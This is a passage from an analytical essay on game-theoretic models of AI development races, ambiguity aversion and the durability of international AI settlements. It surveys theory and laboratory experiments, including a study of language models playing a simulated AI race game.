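Abraham and colleagues summarise the condition as comparing the benefits of being first with the risks of acceleration. The formula favours racing less than this summary suggests, because it weights the benefit of being first by how much acceleration raises a country's chance of getting there. With illustrative values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.3 for *x*, being first is worth 80 more than being second, but accelerating raises the chance of being first only from 0.5 to 0.7. The gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if the disaster cost exceeds 16.

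But a country still gains 16 by accelerating if its rival does, however large the disaster cost is, because one racer is enough to create the whole danger and a second adds nothing to it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reaches a similar result in a model of competing firms, as described by UChicago Harris (2026). Firms may keep racing even when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, because dropping out would give up the chance to win without protecting them from a catastrophe.

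In that model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed when it has more competitors. If one firm credibly commits to going slower, the others slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Speed is therefore a strategic complement, and distrust of rivals should make firms faster. According to UChicago Harris, this also gives firms a selfish reason to support regulation that binds everyone.

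The race would be more like chicken if a second racer made disaster considerably more likely, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues mention but don't work out. If the disaster cost in the example were 10 with one racer and 40 with two, a country would get 66 by accelerating alone, 60 if both were steady, 34 by staying steady while the other accelerated, and 20 if both accelerated. By the same calculation as before, both countries would choose steady development once δ reached 0.3. So it matters whether the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system, whoever has it, or from having several hurried projects at once. Loss of control over a single superintelligence would be the first kind of danger, and a war between two armed rivals would be the second.

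Company leaders' statements suggest a trust dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, and a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a pause by everyone to a race by everyone. They don't show whether either company would keep pausing if it could secretly get ahead.

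### A disaster cost known only as a range

In the RAND model, both countries know the disaster cost. Suppose instead that they know only that it lies between 5 and 25, with the other values unchanged. The next table shows the payoffs at the midpoint and at the top of the range.

| Disaster cost | Both steady | Steady while the rival accelerates | Accelerate while the rival is steady | Both accelerate |
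|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 60 | 29 | 61 | 45 |
| 25 | 60 | 19 | 51 | 35 |

When countries don't know how bad a disaster would be, their choice can depend on which cost they assume. If they use the midpoint of the possible costs, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because accelerating alone brings 61 instead of the 60 from mutual steady development. If they use maxmin, they assume the worst-case cost of 25. This lowers the payoff from accelerating alone to 51, so mutual steady development becomes an equilibrium and they have a chance to cooperate.

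They now face a trust dilemma, however, so doubt about the rival matters. If they put a weight of δ on the worst the rival could do, mutual steady development survives only if

δ ≤ 1 − (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*ₘₐₓ,

where *c*ₘₐₓ is the highest admissible cost. Here the limit is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. If the cost could be as high as 50, it would rise to 0.68. Ambiguity about the technology therefore makes restraint possible, and ambiguity about the rival takes it away again. A warning about the dangers of AI that both governments believe can make up for some distrust between them.

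This works only if both governments are cautious. If one uses maxmin and the other uses the midpoint, the second accelerates, and the first then gains 16 by accelerating too.

Ambiguity about the value of coming second has the opposite effect. Suppose the disaster cost is known to be 18, but the value of coming second could be anywhere from 0 to 40. At the midpoint of 20, steady development is worth 60 if both countries choose it and accelerating alone is worth 58, so the countries can cooperate. Under maxmin, the countries value coming second at 0, the two figures become 50 and 52, and the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. A credible promise to share the benefits with the loser would raise the bottom of the range, so even a quite small share could help prevent a race.

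Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and incremental progress brings benefits before then. Steady development is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if, until it does, countries benefit more from all developing steadily than from accelerating alone. At the midpoint cost of 15, with a 10% chance of AGI in each round, an interim advantage of just over 0.11 per round would be enough to sustain steady development. A government that thinks AGI is imminent would need a much larger advantage.

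### How much trust is enough?

*Racing to Ruin* examines distrust more closely. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop for good, and a disaster can happen only while at least one is still advancing. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they never go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too.

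Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other will never stop, whatever happens. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. They also assume that news of a stop arrives late. With the values from their main example and an average delay of two periods, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profit per period, racing forever about 1.2 times and stopping while the rival races on about 0.7 times. Their formulas then give three zones:

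- With trust below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- With trust between about 9% and 17%, rational firms might stop immediately or never.
- With trust above about 17%, two rational firms probably stop. At 50% trust, the chance that they race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. If the gains from cooperation were smaller, firms would need more trust.

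Each firm in the model expresses its trust as a single probability, so it faces risk rather than ambiguity. If a firm thought the probability lay between 5% and 50% and used the midpoint, it would be well inside the highest zone. Under maxmin, it would compare its options at 5% and wait for proof that the other firm had stopped. If both firms reasoned this way, neither would stop, so neither would ever see that proof.

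Faster news of a rival's conduct makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival will follow sooner, but it also reduces the loss from racing until the other side has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, firms with a little over 8% trust can stop together if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 periods. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race. Below about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile and they can cooperate again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where trust is very low.

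### Hidden progress

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again, while safety research advances steadily. Disaster threatens whenever the most advanced system is ahead of safety, even during a pause. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Below the lower cutoff, firms that start level with safety can't sustain permanent pacing. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a trust dilemma. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing isn't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if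 its rival never slowed down.

Companies can also hide a model until they deploy it. A firm that secretly races during this lag builds a lead that its rival can't quickly undo, so between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half and the discount rate is 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, then by their formula the longest lag at which pacing survives is 0.09 periods at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. If firms knew only that the hazard was between 0.6 and 0.9, those using maxmin would plan for 0.9 and tolerate a lag more than twice as long as firms that used the midpoint, 0.75.

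Outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms can benefit from committing to this kind of openness, which is also the first of Amodei's three steps.

Fear of disaster encourages restraint only if stopping makes the world safer. At the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous even after everyone has stopped developing it. A firm then stops only when the proportional gain from further progress falls to λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ is the current hazard, λ′ is how fast further progress raises it, and *r* is the discount rate. A higher λ lowers this threshold and prolongs the race, because firms in greater danger have less of a future to protect. With λ′ at 0.05 and *r* at 0.1, a firm whose gain is 0.2 stops if the hazard is 0.1 but continues if it is 0.3. A maxmin firm that assumed the highest admissible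 hazard would therefore race for longer, and alarming forecasts could prolong the race unless they also showed that a pause would reduce the danger.

Openness about capabilities raises a separate problem, because rivals may learn that they are nearly level. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that trade safety for speed. They compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close. Overall, public information about capabilities is less risky than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. For AI, this is a reason for caution in publishing exact comparisons if a small lead could bring lasting dominance.

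States in the model know the distribution of capabilities even when they don't know their rival's capability, so the result doesn't apply to a government that has no idea how far ahead the other side might be. Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical example comes closer to that situation. American uncertainty about German progress helped drive the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

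## Models of whether a settlement lasts as news arrives

A settlement on AI would have to last for years, during which its parties would keep learning about the technology and each other. Some of what they learned might give a party a good reason to leave. But a party that uses maxmin may also want to leave without such a reason, contrary to the plan it had when it signed.

Besides the bet with two urns, Ellsberg's 1961 paper describes a bet with one urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bettor using maxmin prefers a $100 bet on "black or yellow" to a $100 bet on "red or yellow". The bettor values the first at $67, because 60 of the 90 balls win, and the second at only $33, because there may be no yellow balls.

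Someone then draws a ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets the bettor switch. The usual way to revise a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each one separately. The chance of red is now between 1/3, if the urn has 60 black balls, and 1, if it has none. The chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, $33 compared with nothing, so the bettor switches from black to red.

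This can't happen to someone who maximizes expected utility. Yellow would have won either bet, so ruling it out doesn't change which bet is better. More generally, Savage's sure-thing principle requires that if two options have the same result in some state, that result not affect the choice between them. The maxmin bettor violates this principle because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones, so the two colors hedged each other until the news ruled out yellow.

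### A government that changes its mind

Suppose a government with a large lead in chips has to decide whether to stay in a settlement. Scaling up present methods has a one-in-three chance of leading to dominance. Otherwise, either new methods that need few chips will lead to it, or nothing will for decades. These two possibilities share the remaining two-thirds chance, but nobody knows how likely each one is. Leaving is better for the government if scaling works, staying is better if new methods work, and the choice makes no difference if neither does. The payoffs are extreme so that they match Ellsberg's bets.

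| Policy | Scaling works | New methods work | Nothing works | Worst expected utility at signing | After "nothing works" is ruled out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 0 |
| Leave | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 33 |

The government signs the settlement and plans to stay in it whatever happens. Halfway through, researchers establish that one of the two approaches will work, but not which one. Scaling is no more likely relative to new methods than before, but the government now wants to leave.

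The reversal can occur even when the government has some idea of the odds. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) finds it in a version of the urn where the chance of each unknown colour is between 1/4 and 5/12. With that range, the government would still change its mind after the news, rating leaving at 44 and staying at 43, but a small inconvenience could keep it from leaving.

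### When news widens the range

In Ellsberg's urn, the bettor began with an exact chance of red and ended with a range. Dilation is the extreme case, in which the range widens whatever the news is. Inspections can cause dilation if nobody knows how far to trust them.

In this version of the running example, the government puts the chance that the other side keeps its promise at exactly 0.8. The share worth 60 then has an expected utility of 48, and the race's worst case is 40, so the government stays in the settlement. Inspectors now report the other side as either compliant or suspicious. Their report might be right 90% of the time, or only 30% of the time if the other side can stage what inspectors see.

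| Report | Chance the promise is kept, if reports are 30% reliable | If 90% reliable | Settlement's worst expected utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compliant | 0.63 | 0.97 | 38 |
| Suspicious | 0.90 | 0.31 | 18 |

The government leaves the settlement whichever report it gets. If it foresees this, it will give up as much as 8 units of utility to keep the inspectors out. It would welcome them only if it were sure their reports were right at least two thirds of the time. An expected-utility maximizer would never give up utility to avoid a free report, since it could ignore the report.

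Capability tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose the government knows that its chance of winning is 0.7 and can take a firm share worth 60. Without a test, it races. If it first takes a test with the same doubtful reliability, its worst-case chance of winning becomes 0.5 after a good result and 0.21 after a bad one, so it accepts the share either way.

Some results might make a maxmin party leave a firm share for the race, but at least one possible result won't. If the race were worth more than 60 under every prior after each result, it would also have been worth more than 60 under every prior beforehand, and the party would never have signed. A doubtful share lacks this safeguard, so an inspection regime for a doubtful promise needs a credible minimum standard of accuracy, because evidence that inspectors are good on average isn't enough for a maxmin party.

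### Restricting the priors

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi explains why every repair gives something up. A theory can fully satisfy only two of three conditions: it allows every kind of ambiguity attitude; it requires dynamic consistency, so that people still want to carry out their plans; and it requires consequentialism, so that choices depend only on what can still happen.

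Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep consistency and consequentialism by limiting which sets of priors a person may have. They require the set to be "rectangular". Take the chance of some piece of news *E* from one admissible prior *P*, and the chances after that news from another, *Q*. The combination,

*R*(*s*) = *P*(*E*) × *Q*(*s* | *E*) for each state *s* in *E*,

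must also belong to the set, and likewise for every other piece of news that might arrive.

Ellsberg's urn fails this test. Under one prior, the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3. Under another, the chance of red once yellow is ruled out is 1/3. Combining the two gives red a chance of 1/9, although everyone knows it is 1/3. To make the set rectangular, the bettor has to let the chance of red range from 1/9 to 1. In the AI example, the government would then rate staying at 0 and leaving at 33 from the start, so it would avoid breaking the settlement by never joining it.

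Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their repair reverses Ellsberg's preference in a similar urn, and that consistency is problematic in such cases. But they distinguish the models a person thinks possible from the set of priors that guides choice. That set may need extra priors so that the person can reason backwards from later decisions. Their approach works more naturally when people think one step at a time. For instance, a government might believe that its lead will grow or shrink by one month each quarter, with a 40% to 60% chance of growth whatever happened before. It could use maxmin with those beliefs without reversing its plans.

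Switching to the smooth ambiguity model doesn't avoid the problem. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that it needs much the same kind of restriction.

### Updating to protect the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism instead. After the news, the decision maker updates only the priors that keep the original plan optimal. In the AI example, the government could discard every prior that gave new methods less than a one-in-six chance. Staying and leaving would then both have a worst case of 33, so the government would be willing to stay. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other rules, including the smooth model and minimax regret. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for using it.

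The drawback is that a person's beliefs now depend on what they had planned and which options were available. Siniscalchi, who shares some of the critics' doubts, describes two bettors who face the same urn and hear that the ball drawn isn't yellow. They differ only in whether their bet would have paid on yellow. Under one version of Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, one bettor keeps a range of probabilities and the other acts on a single number. If ambiguity comes from poor information, it is odd for two people with the same information to perceive different amounts of ambiguity.

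This is less odd as a description of keeping a promise. A government might reasonably say that it considered this news when it signed and won't reopen the question. But then it is keeping to the settlement because of its commitment, and the revised probabilities only justify a decision it has already made. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) develops a compromise based on a weaker form of planning consistency.

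### Planning around a future reversal

*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) develops an idea that the economist Robert Strotz proposed in the 1950s, that people who can't prevent a change of mind should anticipate it and choose the best plan they will actually follow. The government in the AI example would realize that if it signed, it would later leave, which is worth only 33. It would therefore prefer a binding agreement worth 40 to one that would be worth 67 only if it stayed.

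Such a person may also want someone to remove an option in advance, even knowing they will miss it later. Siniscalchi argues that this choice deserves respect as the person's own preference, and that there is no need to treat their present and future selves as rivals in a game.

Siniscalchi also measures how much commitment can matter. In one example, a person bets on which of two outcomes is true and can see a signal first. With illustrative numbers, the prize is 100, the signal is known to be right 90% of the time, and the probability of each outcome could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Someone who could commit to following the signal would value it at 85. Without commitment, it is worth only 5, because the person will bet against it. Under one admissible prior, the signal points to the outcome it does only by mistake, and the maxmin choice depends on that prior.

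### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

Results like this led Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, to reject the claim that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They published the critique in 2009 as *The ambiguity aversion literature*. They accept Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone explains the analysis. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who stand by their choices from Ellsberg's urn would be embarrassed if they saw where those choices lead over time.

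A person who doesn't foresee that news will reverse their preference can pay for something and get no benefit from it. For example, a government might pay 5 to join the settlement, intending to stay, and then leave when news arrives. Whatever happens afterward, it is 5 worse off than if it had never joined. A person who does foresee the reversal may refuse free information to avoid it.

Someone who forces later choices to match an earlier plan can let sunk costs affect those choices. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, a bettor can pay in advance to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. If the price is 3, the bettor pays and must later bet on the colour with unknown odds to keep to the plan. If the price is 4, the bettor doesn't pay and later bets on the colour with known odds. The news and the difference between the remaining bets are the same in both cases.

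Siniscalchi agrees that paying for nothing is irrational but defends the other behaviour. A person who refuses information gives it up to gain commitment, and would never refuse it if commitment were available separately. The sunk cost affects only which plan was best at the start. A person comparing the two plans at a price of zero would make the same later choices.

The two sides also disagree about whether wanting commitment is legitimate. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may throw away cigarettes, because a craving is a fact about the body. In their view, a way of thinking about uncertainty is only a mental model, which people can change if it causes trouble. Siniscalchi replies that if people have reconsidered and still have these preferences, theorists have no more reason to dismiss them than to dismiss a craving. Governments have a simpler reason to want commitment, because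 the officials who react to the news may not be those who signed the settlement.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute Ellsberg's choices to a habit that people wrongly apply in the laboratory. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet often knows more about it or can manipulate the odds, so people learn to avoid such bets. Siniscalchi doubts that this could explain so many experiments in different countries. The explanation partly supports caution in an AI race, because rivals do hide information and influence the odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would analyse that caution with game theory. They would have less sympathy for a government that was averse to ambiguity about whether scaling works, because rivals don't control that.

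Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend departures from the axioms on different grounds, arguing that rational beliefs need justification as well as internal coherence. In one example, an American administration must decide whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the chance that it is, and the best decision at 90% differs from the best decision at 20%. Picking 90% to satisfy the axioms would be a poor basis for a war. The administration could instead keep the peace by default or consider the worst case, though Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither approach is perfectly rational.

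This is a good argument against inventing a probability, but it does not prevent the reversals. Gilboa and colleagues accept some incoherence in order to be honest about what one doesn't know. For the other parties to a settlement, whether a reversal will happen matters more than whether it counts as rational. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) notes that experimenters commonly find people violating dynamic consistency under ambiguity, so negotiators should at least allow for such reversals.

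### Making a settlement last

The simplest safeguard is a penalty for leaving. In the three-path example, the government stays in the settlement after the news arrives if the penalty is more than 33. It should welcome such a penalty when it signs, because the penalty makes its preferred plan possible. Chips held in another country, as Patell and Guest suggest, could serve as a deposit that a party forfeits by leaving, at least until one party became dominant.

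The agreement could also guarantee the government something if scaling works. If staying were worth at least 34 in that case instead of 0, the government would stay after the news even without a penalty for leaving. Such a guarantee might be easier to negotiate than a large deposit, and the others would pay only if scaling worked.

Whether a reversal occurs also depends on when reviews happen and what they ask. The reversal occurs because the parties learn that some path is open but not which one. Waiting until they knew which path was open would avoid it, because each party could decide in advance what to do in every case. Asking first whether scaling works would also avoid it. The government would leave if the answer was yes, but it would have planned to do so from the start, and the others could set the terms accordingly.

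If partial news is unavoidable, parties could commit before it arrives. If each party had to renew its membership for five years just before a major review, it would decide while the hedge was still intact. Siniscalchi mentions two ways to commit, which are signing binding contracts and delegating the later choice to an agent or a machine, though few governments would delegate a decision about dominance.

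Gradual steps can help because, according to Epstein and Schneider, plans and later choices conflict only when an option's results depend on more than the next piece of news. A one-year limit on training runs can't cause this conflict if its benefits depend only on what the parties will know by the end of the year. But a party can keep the benefits it has already received and leave, so later benefits have to depend on continued membership. Some stakes, such as lasting dominance, also can't be split across a series of one-year agreements.

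### Telling a reversal from a shift in power

Agreements also break down for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer has a 0.5 chance of winning and accepts a firm share worth 60. A research result then raises its chance to 0.7 or lowers it to 0.3, with equal probability. If the chance rises, the maximizer leaves the agreement, as it planned. Deals in Taylor's bargaining model can collapse in the same way.

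The two kinds of breakdown call for different terms. The expected-utility party values the agreement at 65 if it can leave freely and at 60 if it can't, so it wants an exit clause. The maxmin party in the three-path example values the agreement at 33 with free exit and 67 without, so it wants an agreement it can't leave. A negotiator could learn something about how a government reasons from which of these it asks for, although a government that plans to betray the others would also want an exit clause.

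Renegotiation works better against shifts in power than against the problem in the inspection example. When power shifts, raising the expected-utility party's share from 60 to 70 would keep it in the settlement. In the inspection example, a share worth 64 would keep the maxmin party in after a report of compliance. After a suspicious report, that party would need a share worth 130, which is more than outright victory is worth, so better inspectors would help more than a better offer.

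A government that uses maxmin is exposed to both shifts in power and maxmin reversals, but shifts in power are probably the greater danger to an AI settlement. They require only that one side's prospects improve, whereas a maxmin reversal depends on a particular pattern of hedges and partial news.

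## Laboratory experiments on ambiguity in strategic games

Experimenters pay people to play small versions of these games to find out how many assume the worst when facing a rival, which can't be worked out from theory. They can also make a controlled comparison that historical cases don't allow. If they tell half the players the exact odds and the other half only a range, and change nothing else, any systematic difference in play comes from the ambiguity.

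Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the conditions under which governments choose between a race and a settlement, though. Players usually decide alone, within minutes, for a few pounds or dollars, whereas governments decide through committees and could lose a war. The share of players who fight or race is therefore a poor guide to how often states would. Whether a change in the rules raises or lowers that share is more informative, although this too could differ when a country's survival is at stake.

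### Doubt about a shared danger

Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, tested 1,500 people representative of Spain by region, age, gender and education. Each player belonged to a group of five and had €5 in a shared safe, which a thief might empty. Players could each pay for better protection, privately and at the same time, but it worked only if the group's payments reached a threshold.

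| What players knew | Risk | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | €5 or €10, equally likely | €5 or €10, no probabilities given |
| Chance of losing everything if the group reached it | 10% | At most 20% |
| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | 90% | At least 80% |

The four treatments combined risk or ambiguity about the threshold with risk or ambiguity about the theft. The known chances of theft were the midpoints of the ambiguous ranges, so a player who used midpoints and treated the two thresholds as equally likely had no reason to behave differently across treatments.

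Maxmin predicts higher payments under ambiguity. Suppose the other four members pay €2 each. With known odds, a fifth member who also pays €2 has a 90% chance of keeping €3, worth €2.70. If the fifth member pays nothing, the group's €8 meets only the lower of the two thresholds, and that member has a 50% chance of keeping €5, worth €2.50. Paying is therefore slightly better. If the threshold and the chance of theft are both ambiguous, a maxmin player assumes the higher threshold and the highest chance of theft, so paying is worth €2.40 and not paying is worth nothing.

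Players paid €2.72 on average, and payments did not differ significantly between any of the three treatments with ambiguity and the one without. The estimates are precise enough to make it unlikely that ambiguity raised the average payment by more than about €0.22.

Cabrales and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may sort odds into rough categories, so that "1 in 10" and "at most 2 in 10" feel much the same. Players already didn't know what the others would pay, so adding a second kind of uncertainty may have made little difference. Their attitudes may also lie between maxmin and its opposite, which assumes the best case.

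Their remaining explanation, concern for the group, is related to the main limit of the result. The average payment was already above the €2 per person needed to reach the higher threshold, so ambiguity had little room to increase it. The instructions also never mentioned that any probabilities were missing, which Ellsberg's bettors could hardly overlook because they had two urns to compare. In a separate test, the participants were almost neutral towards ambiguity on average.

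Players who disliked ambiguity paid less for protection than others, especially when both the threshold and the theft were ambiguous, which is the opposite of what maxmin predicts in this game. Cabrales and colleagues observe that pessimism can also discourage precautions, because the worst outcome is to pay for protection and still lose everything. They conclude that policymakers needn't worry too much about ambiguity, but a €5 game in which most people already cooperated is weak evidence for that.

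Van Driessche, Boun My and Brunette (2024), in *Risk and ambiguity in a public good game*, also found no effect of ambiguity on average. Groups of four students faced a possible climate disaster over ten rounds. The initial chance of disaster was 70%, 83% or 97%, and students in the ambiguous treatment didn't know which. Each student divided 25 tokens between mitigation, which lowered the chance of disaster for everyone, and adaptation, which reduced only that student's own loss. A country faces a similar choice between funding joint safety research and hardening its own data centres.

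Attitudes to risk and ambiguity did affect what individual students chose. In another treatment, students could pay to learn the unknown probability, and did so more than half the time. This information removed the ambiguity completely, so their choice differs from that of the maxmin government that would rather keep doubtful inspectors out.

Other experiments have found that ambiguity reduces cooperation. Van Driessche and colleagues cite Keser and Montmarquette (2008), who found that people contributed less towards preventing a common loss when its probability was ambiguous, and Dannenberg and colleagues (2015), who found that groups cooperated less when they were uncertain how much they had to contribute, and less still when that uncertainty was ambiguous. In the Spanish game, even the higher threshold required only €10 of a group's €25, which may have made it easy to play safe. Governments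 trying to avoid losing control of AI don't know how much restraint would be enough, and they could have to give up far more than two fifths of what they have.

### Doubt about the other players

The ambiguity in those games was about the danger. David Kelsey and Sara le Roux have studied ambiguity about what other people will do, and they found clearer effects. Their 2015 experiment, as Cabrales and colleagues recount, showed that players in coordination games tend to avoid ambiguous strategies. Kelsey and le Roux's 2018 experiment found that ambiguity had a larger effect in games than in decisions people made alone. Ambiguity also had opposite effects in games of strategic complements and games of strategic substitutes, as Eichberger and Kelsey had predicted. This second result supports the idea that distrust can cause a race in a trust dilemma and restraint in chicken.

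People differ a great deal, however. Ivanov (2011) used games to classify players and found that 32% liked ambiguity, 46% were neutral and only 22% were averse. If two players came at random from that population, the chance that at least one was averse would be about 39%, and the chance that both were would be about 5%. Since one pessimist can start a race in a trust dilemma but mutual restraint in chicken may take two, ambiguity aversion would have more opportunities to spoil cooperation than to create it if governments resembled Ivanov's players. (This treats everyone who is averse as averse enough to change their choice, so it overstates both figures.)

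### Preventive war with known odds

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the commitment problem that can lead a declining power to attack. Students at Nanjing Audit University bargained in pairs over 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising power made an offer, and the declining power either accepted it or fought. A war at either stage was fought over all 20 tokens and cost each side 5. The declining power had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

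Fighting at once was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining power. The rising power could hand over at most 10 in the first stage, and its promises about the second stage were not binding. If both players cared only about their average earnings, every game should have ended in an early war. Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature at a time.

| Treatment | Prediction | Early wars |
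|---|---|---:|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| Declining power's first-stage chance is 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Promise about the second stage is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages first | War | 28.9% |
| Same two players meet for 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| War costs each side 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| War costs each side 1 token | War | 71.8% |

Binding promises prevented far fewer wars than the theory predicts. One reason is that in 42% of cases, the rising power's total offer was below the 11 tokens that war was worth. But declining powers also went to war 32% of the time when the offer was 11 or more, so a binding promise may not be enough even when its terms are adequate.

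Wars were only about half as common when players could send messages, even though the messages were not binding. Players seem to have used them to agree on equal splits, either 5 tokens in each stage or all 10 in the first. War almost disappeared in later rounds when it was very costly. Abbink and colleagues are uneasy about that result, since the easiest way to raise the cost of war is to build more destructive weapons. They also warn that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives.

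Everyone in this experiment knew the odds. When rising powers in the baseline treatment offered the full 10 tokens, declining powers accepted more than half the time, although war was worth 11 on average. Risk aversion or a preference for equal splits could explain this. If the odds had been unknown, the same choice might have looked like ambiguity aversion.

### A technology race in the laboratory

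In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies. In each round, a company chose safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The company in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the points.

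The winner, or each tied winner, could then suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. People chose unsafe development about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a 10% treatment that the researchers added later, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other two treatments.

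The payoffs suggest why the maximum risk mattered so little. Because a tiny lead wins the whole prize, a player has a strong reason to make one unsafe choice, even if making one every round would be disastrous. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two companies that always develop safely earn 59 points each. If both always choose unsafe development at a maximum risk of 90%, each can expect fewer than 7. But a single unsafe choice against a rival that is always safe brings only a 10% chance of a setback and has an expected payoff of about 99.

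The researchers then explored what did predict unsafe choices and found that the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor. In the two fullest models, players who had just chosen safe development had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if their rival had just made an unsafe choice. This fits the view that speed is a strategic complement, though the researchers caution that these associations don't establish cause.

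Evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that trailing players took more risks, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind was associated with 27% higher odds of an unsafe choice in one full model and 34% higher odds in the other, but only the second result was statistically significant. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates associate being further behind with lower odds of an unsafe choice. A simpler model that averages over these situations shows no sign that trailing players took more risks.

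Every treatment also included a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe development was due to competition. The setback harmed only the company that suffered it, whereas a loss of control over advanced AI could harm everyone. Players always saw their exact risk, so the experiment involved no ambiguity about the danger.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The models were more extreme than people in both directions, and most also varied less in how they played. The researchers found eleven common patterns of play, all of which appeared among the people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into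 three.

It is unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. Retelling the same game as a different story changed how often the model chose unsafe development by up to 34 percentage points.

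In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). When the prompt described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, the order reversed, with 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. Anyone who uses a language model to predict a rival's behavior could get a different forecast by changing the model or a few words of the prompt.

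### Simulation games with experts

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. They choose policies and fund research, and can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what follows, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

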